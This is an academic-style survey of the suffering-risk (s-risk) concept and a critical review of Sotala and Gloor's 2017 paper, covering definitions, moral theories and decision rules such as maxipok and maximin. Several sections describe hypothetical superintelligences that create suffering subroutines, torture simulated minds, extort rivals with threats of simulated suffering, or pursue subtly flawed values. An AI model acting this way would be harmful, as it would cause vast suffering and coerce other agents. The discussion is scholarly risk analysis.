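# Suffering risks in academic philosophy and risk studies since 2017

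## What is a suffering risk, and how can academic uptake be judged?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. Those who write about such risks mostly discuss the far future, when humanity's descendants or artificial intelligence (AI) might settle other star systems and run enormous numbers of computer-based minds. If even a small share of those minds led miserable lives, their total suffering could far exceed any in history. The term comes from a small research group within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It first appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017).

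The definition combines severity with scale. In *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists in Boston, Max Daniel (2017) explained this with a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One axis is the number of individuals a risk would affect, and the other is how bad the outcome would be for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Lifelong torture is arguably worse, but it too can affect a single person. Factory farming is both severe and widespread, and Daniel placed suffering risks at about the same severity but with a far larger scope. The definition therefore excludes mild discomfort, no matter how many beings feel it, and cruel atrocities confined to one country.

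The scenarios are older than the term. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, described settlers who spread wild animals to other planets, and with them the hunger and early death that most wild animals face. He also imagined civilisations that simulate evolution or warfare in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain, and AI systems that contain "suffering subroutines", components similar enough to a brain's pain processes to suffer themselves. None of this requires malice, since an indifferent civilisation with enough computing power could cause it. The last two scenarios assume that a computer program can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

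### How suffering risk differs from existential risk

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the older and much better known idea. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that this definition lumps together two very different kinds of disaster, the end of humanity and a future full of misery. They added that many people use the term for extinction alone and so leave out the quality of the future.

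Althaus and Gloor give an example of a suffering risk that is not an existential risk. Suppose a future already holds 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The event counts as a suffering risk because it creates so many unhappy beings. Yet there are still ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so it would be odd to say that the civilisation has drastically lost its potential, as Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires. Althaus and Gloor conceded in a footnote that the future does fall short in a weak sense, since the 10^25 could have been happy too, but that shortfall affects only one life in ten billion.

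A sudden catastrophe that killed everyone and left nothing behind would be an existential catastrophe with little suffering by cosmic standards. Other outcomes would combine existential catastrophe with suffering on a cosmic scale, for instance if an AI system displaced humanity and then ran vast numbers of suffering minds for its own purposes.

Members of the group drew the line in different places. Daniel introduced suffering risks as a subclass of existential risks, and the worst of them. A June 2019 note in the published version of his talk allows for exceptions. It describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who believes that the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity's full potential, in which case the suffering risk would not be an existential one. Someone who believes that no civilisation has fulfilled its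 potential while a quarter of its universe is in agony would classify the same outcome as both. The relation between the two concepts therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about what "potential" includes. The definition of existential catastrophe is also unsettled. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the available definitions and considered, among other things, whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value.

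The threshold for a suffering risk has also changed. In 2017 Daniel measured the suffering against all that had existed on Earth, a fixed if unknown amount. The Center on Long-Term Risk now measures it against the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about. This wording appears in the current text of the 2016 essay, which its publisher last edited in August 2019, and in the Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Both thresholds have odd implications. Under the fixed threshold, a civilisation that filled millions of planets with copies of present-day Earth would realise a suffering risk through its size alone, even if most of its inhabitants were glad to be alive. Under the relative threshold, an event that is almost certain to cause enormous suffering may not count, because the expected total already includes that suffering. Comparing the future with the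 event to the future without it avoids this problem. The fixed threshold is easier to apply and matches the 2017 sense of the term.

### The people who introduced the term

Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik with "essentially" coining the term. He first wrote his essay in December 2011 and revised it heavily until October 2013. The Foundational Research Institute, where the idea then developed, dates from July 2013, according to *Center on Long-Term Risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced in March of that year that the institute had taken this name, partly because "institute" seemed too grand for so small a group. A forum thread, *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund?* (2020), includes the group's own count of about ten full-time equivalents.

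Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, in 2020 (EA Forum, *Center for Reducing Suffering*). Its stated top priority is avoiding worst-case futures. These two centres and the effective altruists who work closely with them make up the originating community.

### The moral views in the background

The definition of a suffering risk picks out outcomes by how much severe suffering they contain, without relying on a moral theory. Almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal, but deciding how much to give up to prevent such outcomes requires moral theory.

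Most people in the community that originated the concept hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Knutsson and Vinding, who are sympathetic to these views, say that a view can be more or less suffering-focused. On the strictest views, our only duty is to minimise suffering. Others give happiness some weight, but less than suffering, or combine a strong duty to relieve suffering with rights and respect for people's autonomy. Critics usually target the strictest version. Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka's complaint that it would have us create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatic people in which one person has a brief toothache. This is a serious problem for the strict view, but much less of one for someone whose concern is torture and comparable agony, as Knutsson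 and Vinding's is.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It rests on the moral claim that future beings matter and may greatly outnumber those alive today, and on the practical claim that people now can predictably affect those beings' lives. The practical claim is more vulnerable. The *Beginner's guide* itself acknowledges the objection that the distant effects of present actions may be too uncertain for anyone to know which actions reduce suffering risks.

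A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people with different levels of welfare. Assessing suffering risks requires one because nearly all the beings who could be affected do not exist yet, and the choice is often between futures with entirely different populations. The simplest theory adds up everyone's welfare. Under that theory, the future with 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy beings is very good. A rival idea, called the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. If the happy lives count for nothing, the same future is worse than an empty universe.

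Althaus and Gloor expressed the disagreement through what they called a normative exchange rate, k, the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Preventing human extinction is then good on balance only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is greater than k. In their example, if each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, the ratio is ten billion, and one would need a k above that to judge the future bad on balance. Some philosophers hold lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU), the view that some depth of lifetime suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of well-being in other lives, so no finite k applies.

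The actual ratio is unknown. Althaus and Gloor reported that notable effective altruists had privately put it at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high, but accepted that the ratio was probably above one if extreme happiness and extreme suffering weigh the same. The formula is useful mainly because it separates how the future will probably go from how much the bad parts should count, two questions that people tend to conflate. People who care about suffering risks can disagree about the importance of human survival because they answer either question differently.

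### Articles, working papers, institute reports and forum posts

Much of the writing on suffering risks has never appeared in an academic journal. Before a journal publishes a peer-reviewed article, an editor sends the manuscript to specialists, who can demand changes or recommend rejection. Standards vary between journals and reviewers miss many mistakes, but at least someone with no stake in the author's project has read the argument critically.

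A working paper is a scholarly manuscript that its author circulates before journal publication, or sometimes instead of it. For example, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued Greaves's survey in September 2023 as number 8 in that year's working paper series. Working papers may be as careful as journal articles, and economists and philosophers routinely cite them, but readers cannot assume that outside reviewers have approved them.

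The organisation that employs the authors also decides whether to publish an institute report, such as the 2016 essay by Althaus and Gloor. It can also change the report after publication, so a scholar who cites "Althaus and Gloor 2016" for the definition of suffering risk may be citing wording from 2019.

Forum posts are among the least formal sources. On the EA Forum, authors publish without an editor's approval, and any scrutiny comes afterwards in the comments. Some posts are casual, while others, like Knutsson and Vinding's introduction, are close to an academic survey in tone and structure. The Center on Long-Term Risk partly explained the heavy reliance on informal outlets when it changed its name in 2020, saying that it works in areas where academic publications are less common and that it also makes grants, hosts workshops and advises people on their careers.

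### Four kinds of uptake

Scholars may only mention a concept, as when an author lists suffering risks in a footnote among the things that could go wrong with AI. Or they may use it, so that their own argument depends on it, as when an author argues against settling space on the ground that settlement would make suffering risks more likely. A simple check is whether the argument still stands without the sentence that contains the term. If it does, the author has only mentioned the concept.

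Others challenge the concept, for example by arguing that its definition is too vague, that the outcomes are too improbable to deserve attention, or that the moral views behind prioritizing suffering risks are false. A challenge is good evidence of uptake, often better than a friendly mention, because few academics write an article about an idea they think isn't worth discussing.

Parallel work is harder to find because it addresses the same question without using the term. For example, Daniel pointed out that Bostrom had discussed suffering risks from artificial minds under the name "mindcrime", and Althaus and Gloor noted that he had also written about a "hyper-existential catastrophe". Such work shows that the question interests people outside the community where the concept originated, but it does not show that the concept influenced them. In some cases the influence may have run the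 other way.

Use of the idea by an outsider is stronger evidence of spread than use by someone at one of the two centres. In clear cases, affiliation shows who is an insider. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page, for instance, lists Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, a book about suffering risks, so both are plainly insider works. It is harder to classify university philosophers who share effective altruism's interest in the far future but do not work closely with either centre. Treating them as outsiders is reasonable but generous, since some will have met the idea through the same forums and conferences as the people who invented it.

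A citation count does not reflect these distinctions. Suppose a paper on suffering risks has fifty citations, of which twenty come from the author's colleagues and their close collaborators, and twenty-five are passing references in lists of AI dangers. The remaining five could be anything from a detailed refutation to an article that builds on the concept. Another paper with only eight citations might have had more effect.

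Citation counts also depend on what a database includes. Databases treat working papers and institute reports inconsistently and mostly leave out forum posts, where a good deal of the discussion takes place. One work can also exist in several versions. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) is available both as an article in the journal *Global Policy* and as a working paper. Sotala and Gloor's paper is on pages 389 to 400 of the journal, while the copy on the institute's website is labelled "version 2017.1" and starts at page 501. A database may split the citations between two such records or count some of them twice. Citations are also an imperfect sign of interest in the subject. A computer scientist with no interest in suffering might cite Sotala and Gloor for a remark about superintelligence, and a philosopher who spends a whole article on the suffering of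 artificial minds may never have heard of them.

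## What did the first journal paper argue in 2017?

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor worked for the Foundational Research Institute when they wrote the paper. Sotala had earlier worked on predicting AI progress at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. He described this background in the Future of Life Institute interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Most people writing about its dangers at the time worried about extinction. Sotala and Gloor wanted to show that suffering risks deserve comparable attention, and that a superintelligence could either cause the suffering or prevent it.

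Sotala and Gloor begin by arguing that a risk merits work only if the outcome is severe enough, it has a reasonable probability, and people can make it less likely or less bad. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Sotala, gave an example that fails each condition. You will certainly lose a hair next week, but it doesn't matter. A stranger who threatens to simulate 10^40 suffering minds unless you give him a million dollars describes something terrible, but he is almost certainly lying. The death of the universe is terrible and likely, but nobody can do anything about it.

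Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks meet all three conditions, and conclude from this that work on them is comparable in importance to work on extinction. This does not follow, because the conditions are minimum requirements, and two risks can both meet them while one is a thousand times more likely than the other. Showing that the two kinds of work matter about equally requires comparing the risks on each condition.

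### Outcomes worse than extinction

The comparison of severity starts from the grid that Daniel used in his talk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, first drew it with six cells, for personal, local and global risks that were either "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks fill the global, terminal cell. In his 2013 article Bostrom enlarged the diagram and added a further level of severity, "hellish", in brackets and without an example. Sotala and Gloor's version is smaller, with an example in every cell:

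| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Long torture followed by death |

Sotala and Gloor took the empty column in Bostrom's diagram to imply that he still regarded extinction as the worst outcome. But his text suggests otherwise, since he wrote that risks become more serious towards the upper right of the diagram, where a hellish fate for all future generations would go. He also counted anything of "at least" crushing severity and pan-generational scope as an existential risk. Sotala and Gloor did add an account of how a hellish outcome could come about, which Bostrom had not provided.

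Sotala and Gloor draw on medicine for evidence that some fates are worse than death. In a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most respondents rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that these patients may not have experienced the conditions they were judging, but add that some people who do live with terrible conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal. This evidence shows that many people rank some lives below death, but it is weaker support for the claim that a civilisation's fate can be worse than extinction. A civilisation does not feel anything, so judging its fate means adding up or otherwise comparing the lives within it, and moral theories disagree about how to do that.

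### Three kinds of suffering outcome

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population at some time suffers so badly and in such large numbers that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some time have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones across all of time. A future can fit more than one of these categories.

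In this invented future, numbers are in trillions of lives. Everyone lives at one of two dates, and earlier generations are too small to affect the totals. All the suffering on Earth so far is assumed to equal one trillion hellish lives.

| Date | Mostly happy lives | Mostly unhappy lives | Hellish lives (among the unhappy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3000 | 400 | 600 | 100 |
| Year 10,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
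| All lives | 99,400 | 1,600 | 1,100 |

The year 3000 is a net suffering outcome, because there are 600 trillion unhappy lives and 400 trillion happy ones. It is also an astronomical suffering outcome, with a hundred times the suffering of Earth's past. By the year 10,000, happy lives outnumber unhappy ones by 99 to 1, so there is no longer a net suffering outcome, but the astronomical suffering is ten times greater than in 3000. Happy lives far outnumber unhappy ones over all time, so the future as a whole is not a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

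If this civilisation died out soon after the year 3000, the totals would be 400 trillion happy lives and 600 trillion unhappy ones, making the future a pan-generational net suffering outcome. By surviving, the civilisation avoids the worst of the three labels but adds 1,000 trillion hellish lives. The typology leaves open the moral question of whether that is an improvement.

The two "net" categories are flawed because they count lives and ignore how good or bad each one is. Sotala and Gloor use what they call a simplified calculus, in which a mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy one −1 and a life that never happens 0. Suppose that 51 people have lives slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each, while 49 have wonderful lives at +10 each. Most of these people are unhappy, yet total welfare is +439. A net suffering outcome also does not have to be astronomical. If five billion people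 on a planet of eight billion had somewhat more suffering than happiness in their lives, the outcome would count as net suffering but fall far short of the paper's definition of a suffering risk. Sotala said in the interview that humanity's present effect on the world might already be negative on balance if one counts factory-farmed animals, though he called the point controversial. Of the three categories, only astronomical suffering matches the definition of a suffering risk.

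### What different moral views imply

Sotala and Gloor then ask how several moral views would judge these outcomes. Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, weighting them equally, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. They would prefer no suffering, but they could accept astronomical or net suffering if it came with a larger amount of happiness. Sotala and Gloor say classical utilitarians would reject a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances. This is true if every life scores +1 or −1, but not in cases like the one with 51 and 49 people.

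Other theories add up different goods, such as satisfied preferences or human flourishing. Sotala and Gloor point out that beings in agony probably have few of those goods either. On rights-based theories, suffering risks are bad if people or animals have a right to decent treatment, or if the suffering violates another right, as when a mind in agony cannot escape and so lacks meaningful autonomy. The survey covers this in one paragraph and does not settle whether a being who may never exist has rights that could bind anyone now.

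Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If this view is applied to all minds everywhere and gives the worst off enough extra weight, it favours rescuing people from hellish conditions over adding more flourishing lives. A prioritarian who gave the worst off only a little extra weight could still accept the future in the table.

The remaining views are suffering-focused. One, related to the Asymmetry, is that making existing people happy matters more than creating happy people. Another, close to LTNU, is that no happiness can outweigh torture. A third, which Buddhists and Epicureans have held, is that happiness is the absence of suffering and pleasure is valuable only because it relieves our cravings. All three support giving suffering risks a high priority. Sotala and Gloor did not survey opposing intuitions, explaining in a footnote that they wanted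 only to show that many people would care about such risks. Sotala acknowledged in the interview that many effective altruists reject the first view and that there are good arguments against the second.

From this survey they conclude that preventing suffering risks is a common interest of many value systems. As a claim about what is bad, other things being equal, this is right and fairly easy to accept. It is less helpful when preventing these risks means giving up something else of value. A classical utilitarian and someone who thinks torture can never be outweighed will both regret the 1,100 trillion hellish lives in the table, but disagree about whether that future should happen. Sotala gave a more practical case, in which some other danger is about to destroy humanity and an unreliable AI system might prevent it. If everyone will die anyway, switching the system on looks sensible, unless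 it has a sizeable chance of producing something worse than death.

The two authors want people with different values to look for measures that reduce one kind of risk without increasing the other. This is sensible advice, but it works only if such measures exist.

### Outcomes that a superintelligence could prevent

Sotala and Gloor sort the possible causes of astronomical suffering by the role a superintelligence would play. They use Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton with humane values could stop almost any disaster, and they thought superintelligence was the most likely route to one in the near future. They see two main dangers without it.

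Bad incentives are one possible cause of suffering risks. Bostrom had imagined an economy in which uploads, computer copies of human brains, work without pause. Nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive, and if anxious ones worked harder, competition would favour anxiety. The economist Robin Hanson expected such workers to be mostly happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. They also cite the blogger Scott Alexander on arms races and similar traps, in which people have to sacrifice something they value or lose to competitors who will. All countries might be better off if they halved their armies and spent the savings on infrastructure, but none has a reason to go first.

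They add two general arguments that things tend to turn out badly. The first is the "Anna Karenina principle", that success often requires many things to go right, while a single fault is enough for failure. The second is that psychologists have found that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, but the lift from a marriage or a new job soon fades. Together, these arguments imply that undirected change is likely to be harmful and that the harm tends to last.

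I would not put much weight on these two arguments. The Anna Karenina principle is a reason to expect failure, but most ways for a civilisation to fail do not involve enormous numbers of minds in agony. It could stagnate, die out, or be replaced by machines without feelings. The psychological findings are about humans, whose reactions evolved, while the minds in most of the paper's scenarios would be artificial. Sotala and Gloor themselves cite a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who reported more satisfaction with life than one might expect. They answer that life satisfaction is different from the absence of painful feelings, and leave a proper review of that research to others.

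The other danger is technology that makes cruelty easier. Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people today still want criminals to suffer. The paper mentions a perpetrator of the Columbine school massacre who wrote about his wish to torture people, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tortured its own defectors. With better technology, a state could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. Players might also fight vast simulated wars against characters that could feel their wounds. One player commonly kills thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game, so a popular game of this kind could contain many more victims than players. This would happen only if game designers used characters that can feel. Unfeeling ones would presumably be cheaper and just as entertaining, except to sadists.

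### Outcomes that a superintelligence could cause

The first of the three mechanisms in this group is the suffering subroutine, an idea Sotala and Gloor took from Tomasik. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed worker robots or software agents might therefore build them to feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to make them useful. It might also lack empathy, which humans have for evolutionary reasons that need not apply to a machine with no rivals. Sotala and Gloor also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight, while positive ones lead people to play and explore and so build up their abilities. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers with fixed duties might therefore find it useful for them to feel fear but not joy.

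How common such suffering would be depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent AI would create sufferers by accident all the time if very simple algorithms can suffer, but less often if suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of model of oneself.

An AI could produce suffering subroutines because its makers taught it to care only about humans, or because it cared about nobody. More surprisingly, an AI that followed a recognisable moral theory, classical utilitarianism, might also cause suffering. Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space, which comes to about 3 × 10^21 a year. An AI that took this figure literally might build robots that suffer if developing painless ones would take longer.

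The second mechanism is mind crime, Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. A superintelligence might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study their psychology and then delete them. It might rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common alien civilisations are, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. It could also torture simulated minds, or threaten to, in order to extort concessions from another agent that cares about suffering. Humans could also be responsible. If the first superintelligence gave every living person a galaxy to run without any rules, some would use it for cruelty.

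The third mechanism is flawed realization, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but with one disastrous mistake. Doctors and moralists in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth, partly because they feared it would cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the mother's pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to ideas like that, or to the many human traditions that celebrate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor conclude that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of utopia could cause far more suffering than one whose goals had nothing to do with ours.

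The term "flawed realisation" comes from Bostrom, but its meaning has changed. In his 2013 article, it means that humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. His main examples include a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness and a future full of minds much less happy than they might have been. Sotala and Gloor's near miss is much narrower and more alarming.

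### What they proposed to do

They first recommend continuing alignment research, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. Most people do not want astronomical suffering, so an aligned superintelligence would avoid causing it and try to stop others from doing so. For similar reasons, they favour political measures against arms races and international turmoil, which could lead people to build AI in haste.

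The first recommendation fits badly with what Sotala and Gloor say about near misses. If a slightly wrong AI is more dangerous than a completely alien one, alignment research that partly succeeds could make suffering risks worse. Suppose that without further research there is a 90 per cent chance of an AI with alien goals, a 5 per cent chance of a near miss and a 5 per cent chance of full success, and that astronomical suffering follows in 1 per cent of the alien cases, 10 per cent of the near misses and none of the successes. The total risk is 1.4 per cent. If research changes the chances to 50, 15 and 35 per cent, the risk rises to 2 per cent, even though full success is seven times as likely. If success rises to 35 per cent but near misses stay at 5 per cent, the risk falls to 1.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the recommendation depends on how many extra near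 misses the research would produce for each extra success, which Sotala and Gloor never discuss.

Their more specific proposals partly address this problem. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, had argued that people who want to reduce suffering should identify the futures they least want and steer AI away from them, instead of concentrating on one ideal future. This "fail-safe" approach, as he called it, may be easier than getting every detail of human values right. The 2017 paper develops it into a proposal for fallback goals. An AI would have a main goal and a simpler, less ambitious one that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and engineers would have to make sure that the switch happened at the right moment. A fallback goal of reducing suffering could also backfire, because rival superintelligences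 could threaten to create suffering in order to control the AI.

The next proposal, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment, is to separate safe designs from dangerous ones. If an AI contained a complete description of what humans value, V, and tried to maximise it, one misplaced minus sign would make it maximise −V, which might produce the worst possible world. Yudkowsky suggested never putting a complete description of human values into the machine, so that flipping a sign could not identify any state worse than death. An extortionist who obtained the AI's goals would also learn less from them. But some of the alignment research Sotala and Gloor recommend, including Sotala's own work on value learning, aims to teach AI systems what humans value. Each approach may be right for a different kind of system, but the paper does not discuss how to choose between them.

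Finally, Sotala and Gloor ask for research on suffering itself. Knowing which physical or computational processes produce suffering would help people judge how likely suffering subroutines are. It might also show whether engineers could build minds that run on "gradients of bliss", the philosopher David Pearce's idea that more and less pleasant states could do the job pain does now. To study extortion, they recommend economics, game theory and decision theory. These research proposals are their least controversial, because people who disagree about almost everything else in the paper could still want the answers.

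### Is the probability comparable to that of extinction?

In the abstract, Sotala and Gloor write that suffering risks are "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". The body of the paper gives reasons to think such outcomes are possible, but it doesn't estimate the probability of either suffering risks or extinction. In the interview, Sotala answered "Yeah, exactly" when Perry summed up the risks as being of comparable probability, but minutes later he said it was "impossible to really give any probability estimates" and that he knew of no formal analysis comparing the conditions that would lead to each kind of disaster. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined total existential risk typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent for this century, relying heavily on subjective judgement. Those figures include more than extinction, but they give an idea of how large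 a "comparable" probability would have to be.

The number of scenarios in the paper may make the overall risk look larger than it is, because four of them share an assumption. Suffering subroutines, mind crime, miserable uploads and wounded game characters all require that computer programs can suffer. If programs cannot suffer, all four scenarios fail, and the paper is left mainly with cruelty to living creatures and AI systems that fill space with biological beings.

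Sotala and Gloor discuss two arguments that the future will go well. West (2017) posted the first, *An argument for why the future may be good*, on the EA Forum that July, six weeks before they submitted their manuscript. He argues that humans are more often lazy than evil. People keep animals in factory farms because it is a cheap way to produce meat, so the farms will close if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper. Machines similarly reduced the demand for slaves. West conceded that his argument did not conclusively answer worries about suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor quote this concession and add the example of simulated game worlds.

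They could have drawn a better reply from their own paper. West's argument works if the most efficient way to do something usually involves no suffering. The argument about subroutines starts from the possibility that pain is the most efficient way to control a worker. Both arguments therefore depend on whether the most efficient minds capable of the work suffer, and neither side had evidence about that.

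Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, made the other argument. He considered matter engineered to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible for each unit of energy. If such matter produces a million times more feeling than ordinary minds do, and a civilisation spends 0.2 per cent of its energy on engineered pleasure and 0.1 per cent on engineered suffering, the extra 0.1 per cent spent on pleasure outweighs everything else, even if all the ordinary minds are miserable. A slight preference for kindness would therefore make the total positive, provided that pleasure and suffering take the same energy to produce. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, unless an uncompassionate singleton prevents anyone from creating the pleasure. They add that the same technology makes astronomical suffering more likely, since some people might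 produce the suffering to extort others.

I think this exchange weakens the abstract's claim more than they acknowledge. Only the pan-generational outcomes would be as bad as extinction or worse on nearly every moral view, and Shulman's argument is a reason to think those improbable. Astronomical suffering in a mostly happy future is more plausible, but classical utilitarians and many others would not consider it as bad as extinction. So the severity claim and the probability claim are most convincing for different types of outcome. People with strongly suffering-focused views don't face this difficulty, because they consider astronomical suffering bad enough in any future.

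### Maxipok and maximin

The paper ends with maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. His 2013 version is to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor do not reject the rule, but they complain, as Althaus and Gloor did the year before, that people who discuss existential catastrophe think mostly of extinction.

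The 2017 paper could have taken its criticism of maxipok further. Maxipok gives all existential catastrophes the same weight. If one policy carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and another a 9 per cent chance of a permanent global hellscape, with no other risk of catastrophe, someone who follows maxipok has to choose the second. The rule also gives no reason to prevent astronomical suffering in a future that is OK overall. Émile Torres soon attacked maxipok in the debate about space settlement. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) later objected instead to its assumption that futures divide sharply into very good and nearly worthless ones.

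Sotala and Gloor are less cautious about maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom had jokingly dismissed it, arguing that nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, since a physical event in a distant galaxy could wipe us out at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever we do, so a follower of maximin should assume the end is near and start partying. Sotala and Gloor call this argument incorrect because there are worse outcomes than extinction, and these contribute significantly to the expected value of AI. They say maximin correctly implies that we should avoid the worst suffering outcomes, and so may not differ much from maxipok.

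Sotala and Gloor are right that Bostrom treats extinction as the worst case, and right to object, but the rest of their defence of maximin fails. Expected value depends on probabilities, which maximin ignores, so the contribution of bad outcomes to expected value is irrelevant to the rule. Bostrom's joke also applies to hellscapes. If no available action reduces the chance of a hellscape to zero, the hellscape is the worst case whatever we do, and maximin gives no reason to cut its probability from 5 per cent to a millionth of 1 per cent. Now suppose that one action would cause certain extinction and so rule out every hellscape. Its worst case is better than that of any alternative, so maximin selects it, while maxipok ranks it last. Sotala and Gloor allow that there may be other reasons to reject maximin, and their case for taking suffering risks seriously does not depend on the rule.

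### How the paper reached print

In 2017 *Informatica*, a computing journal published by the Slovene Society Informatika, devoted an issue to superintelligence. In his *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction*, Matjaž Gams (2017) wrote that colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had helped him find the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who "gave a major boost" to the project. Three more guest editors joined within weeks, and Gams describes them all. Nell Watson was an engineer and futurist. Ryan Carey had founded the EA Forum and edited the *Effective Altruism Handbook*. Matthijs Maas was a doctoral student working on law and catastrophic risk and an associate of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Yampolskiy, also an associate of that institute, had written a survey of AI risks with Sotala two years earlier.

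The journal received the manuscript on 31 August 2017 and published the issue on 29 December. Sotala and Gloor's was the first of seven research papers, and the others included work on life extension, brain probes and computer algebra. Another, by Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Yampolskiy, used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur for a disaster, to locate disagreements about the risk from superintelligence. When Perry asked how to compare the probabilities of suffering and extinction, Sotala mentioned Baum's fault trees as the nearest existing work. The guest editors, Carey, Maas and colleagues (2017), were more careful than the abstract, writing in *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* that suffering risks "may be" of comparable severity and probability.

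Informatica's rules require at least two referees from outside the author's country to approve a scientific paper, according to the front matter of its *Special Issue* (2017). Sotala and Gloor thank two anonymous reviewers, whose fields are unknown. A reviewer from computer science could have judged the sections on AI without noticing the problem with maximin. Sotala and Gloor also thank five named people, including Althaus, Baumann and Daniel, who came from the community that developed the concept of suffering risks, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had worked with Sotala on AI forecasts.

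According to a footnote, the section on suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realization reprints material from Gloor's institute report of June 2016, which had not been "formally published before". The paper's central account of how a superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering had been public for more than a year when the two referees read it, and later scholars who cite the 2017 paper for these mechanisms are also citing Gloor's earlier work.

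## Would settling space be a suffering risk?

Sotala and Gloor kept maxipok and asked only that its users think about more than extinction. About six months later, Émile Torres attacked the rule itself in "Space colonization and suffering risks: Reassessing the 'maxipok rule'" (2018, under the byline Phil Torres), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Futures*. The article challenged Bostrom's 2003 argument that lives are lost with every second of delay in settling space, which had led him to put safely reaching a settled future above almost everything else. Torres expected a settled universe to be violent and miserable, and wrote of settlement that "the longer the delay, the better".

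### From new species to war

Torres explained the argument to general readers in the magazine Nautilus the same year, crediting the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, then unpublished, as the inspiration. Torres argued that settlers on different planets would adapt to different conditions, as animals do when they reach a new island. Torres expected deliberate changes to bodies and brains to matter much more than natural selection, and to produce beings with emotions, abilities and lifespans unlike ours. Languages, religions and political systems would diverge too. Eventually one population might be unable to understand another's motives, or might doubt that its members were conscious and could feel pain, and so have less reason to spare them.

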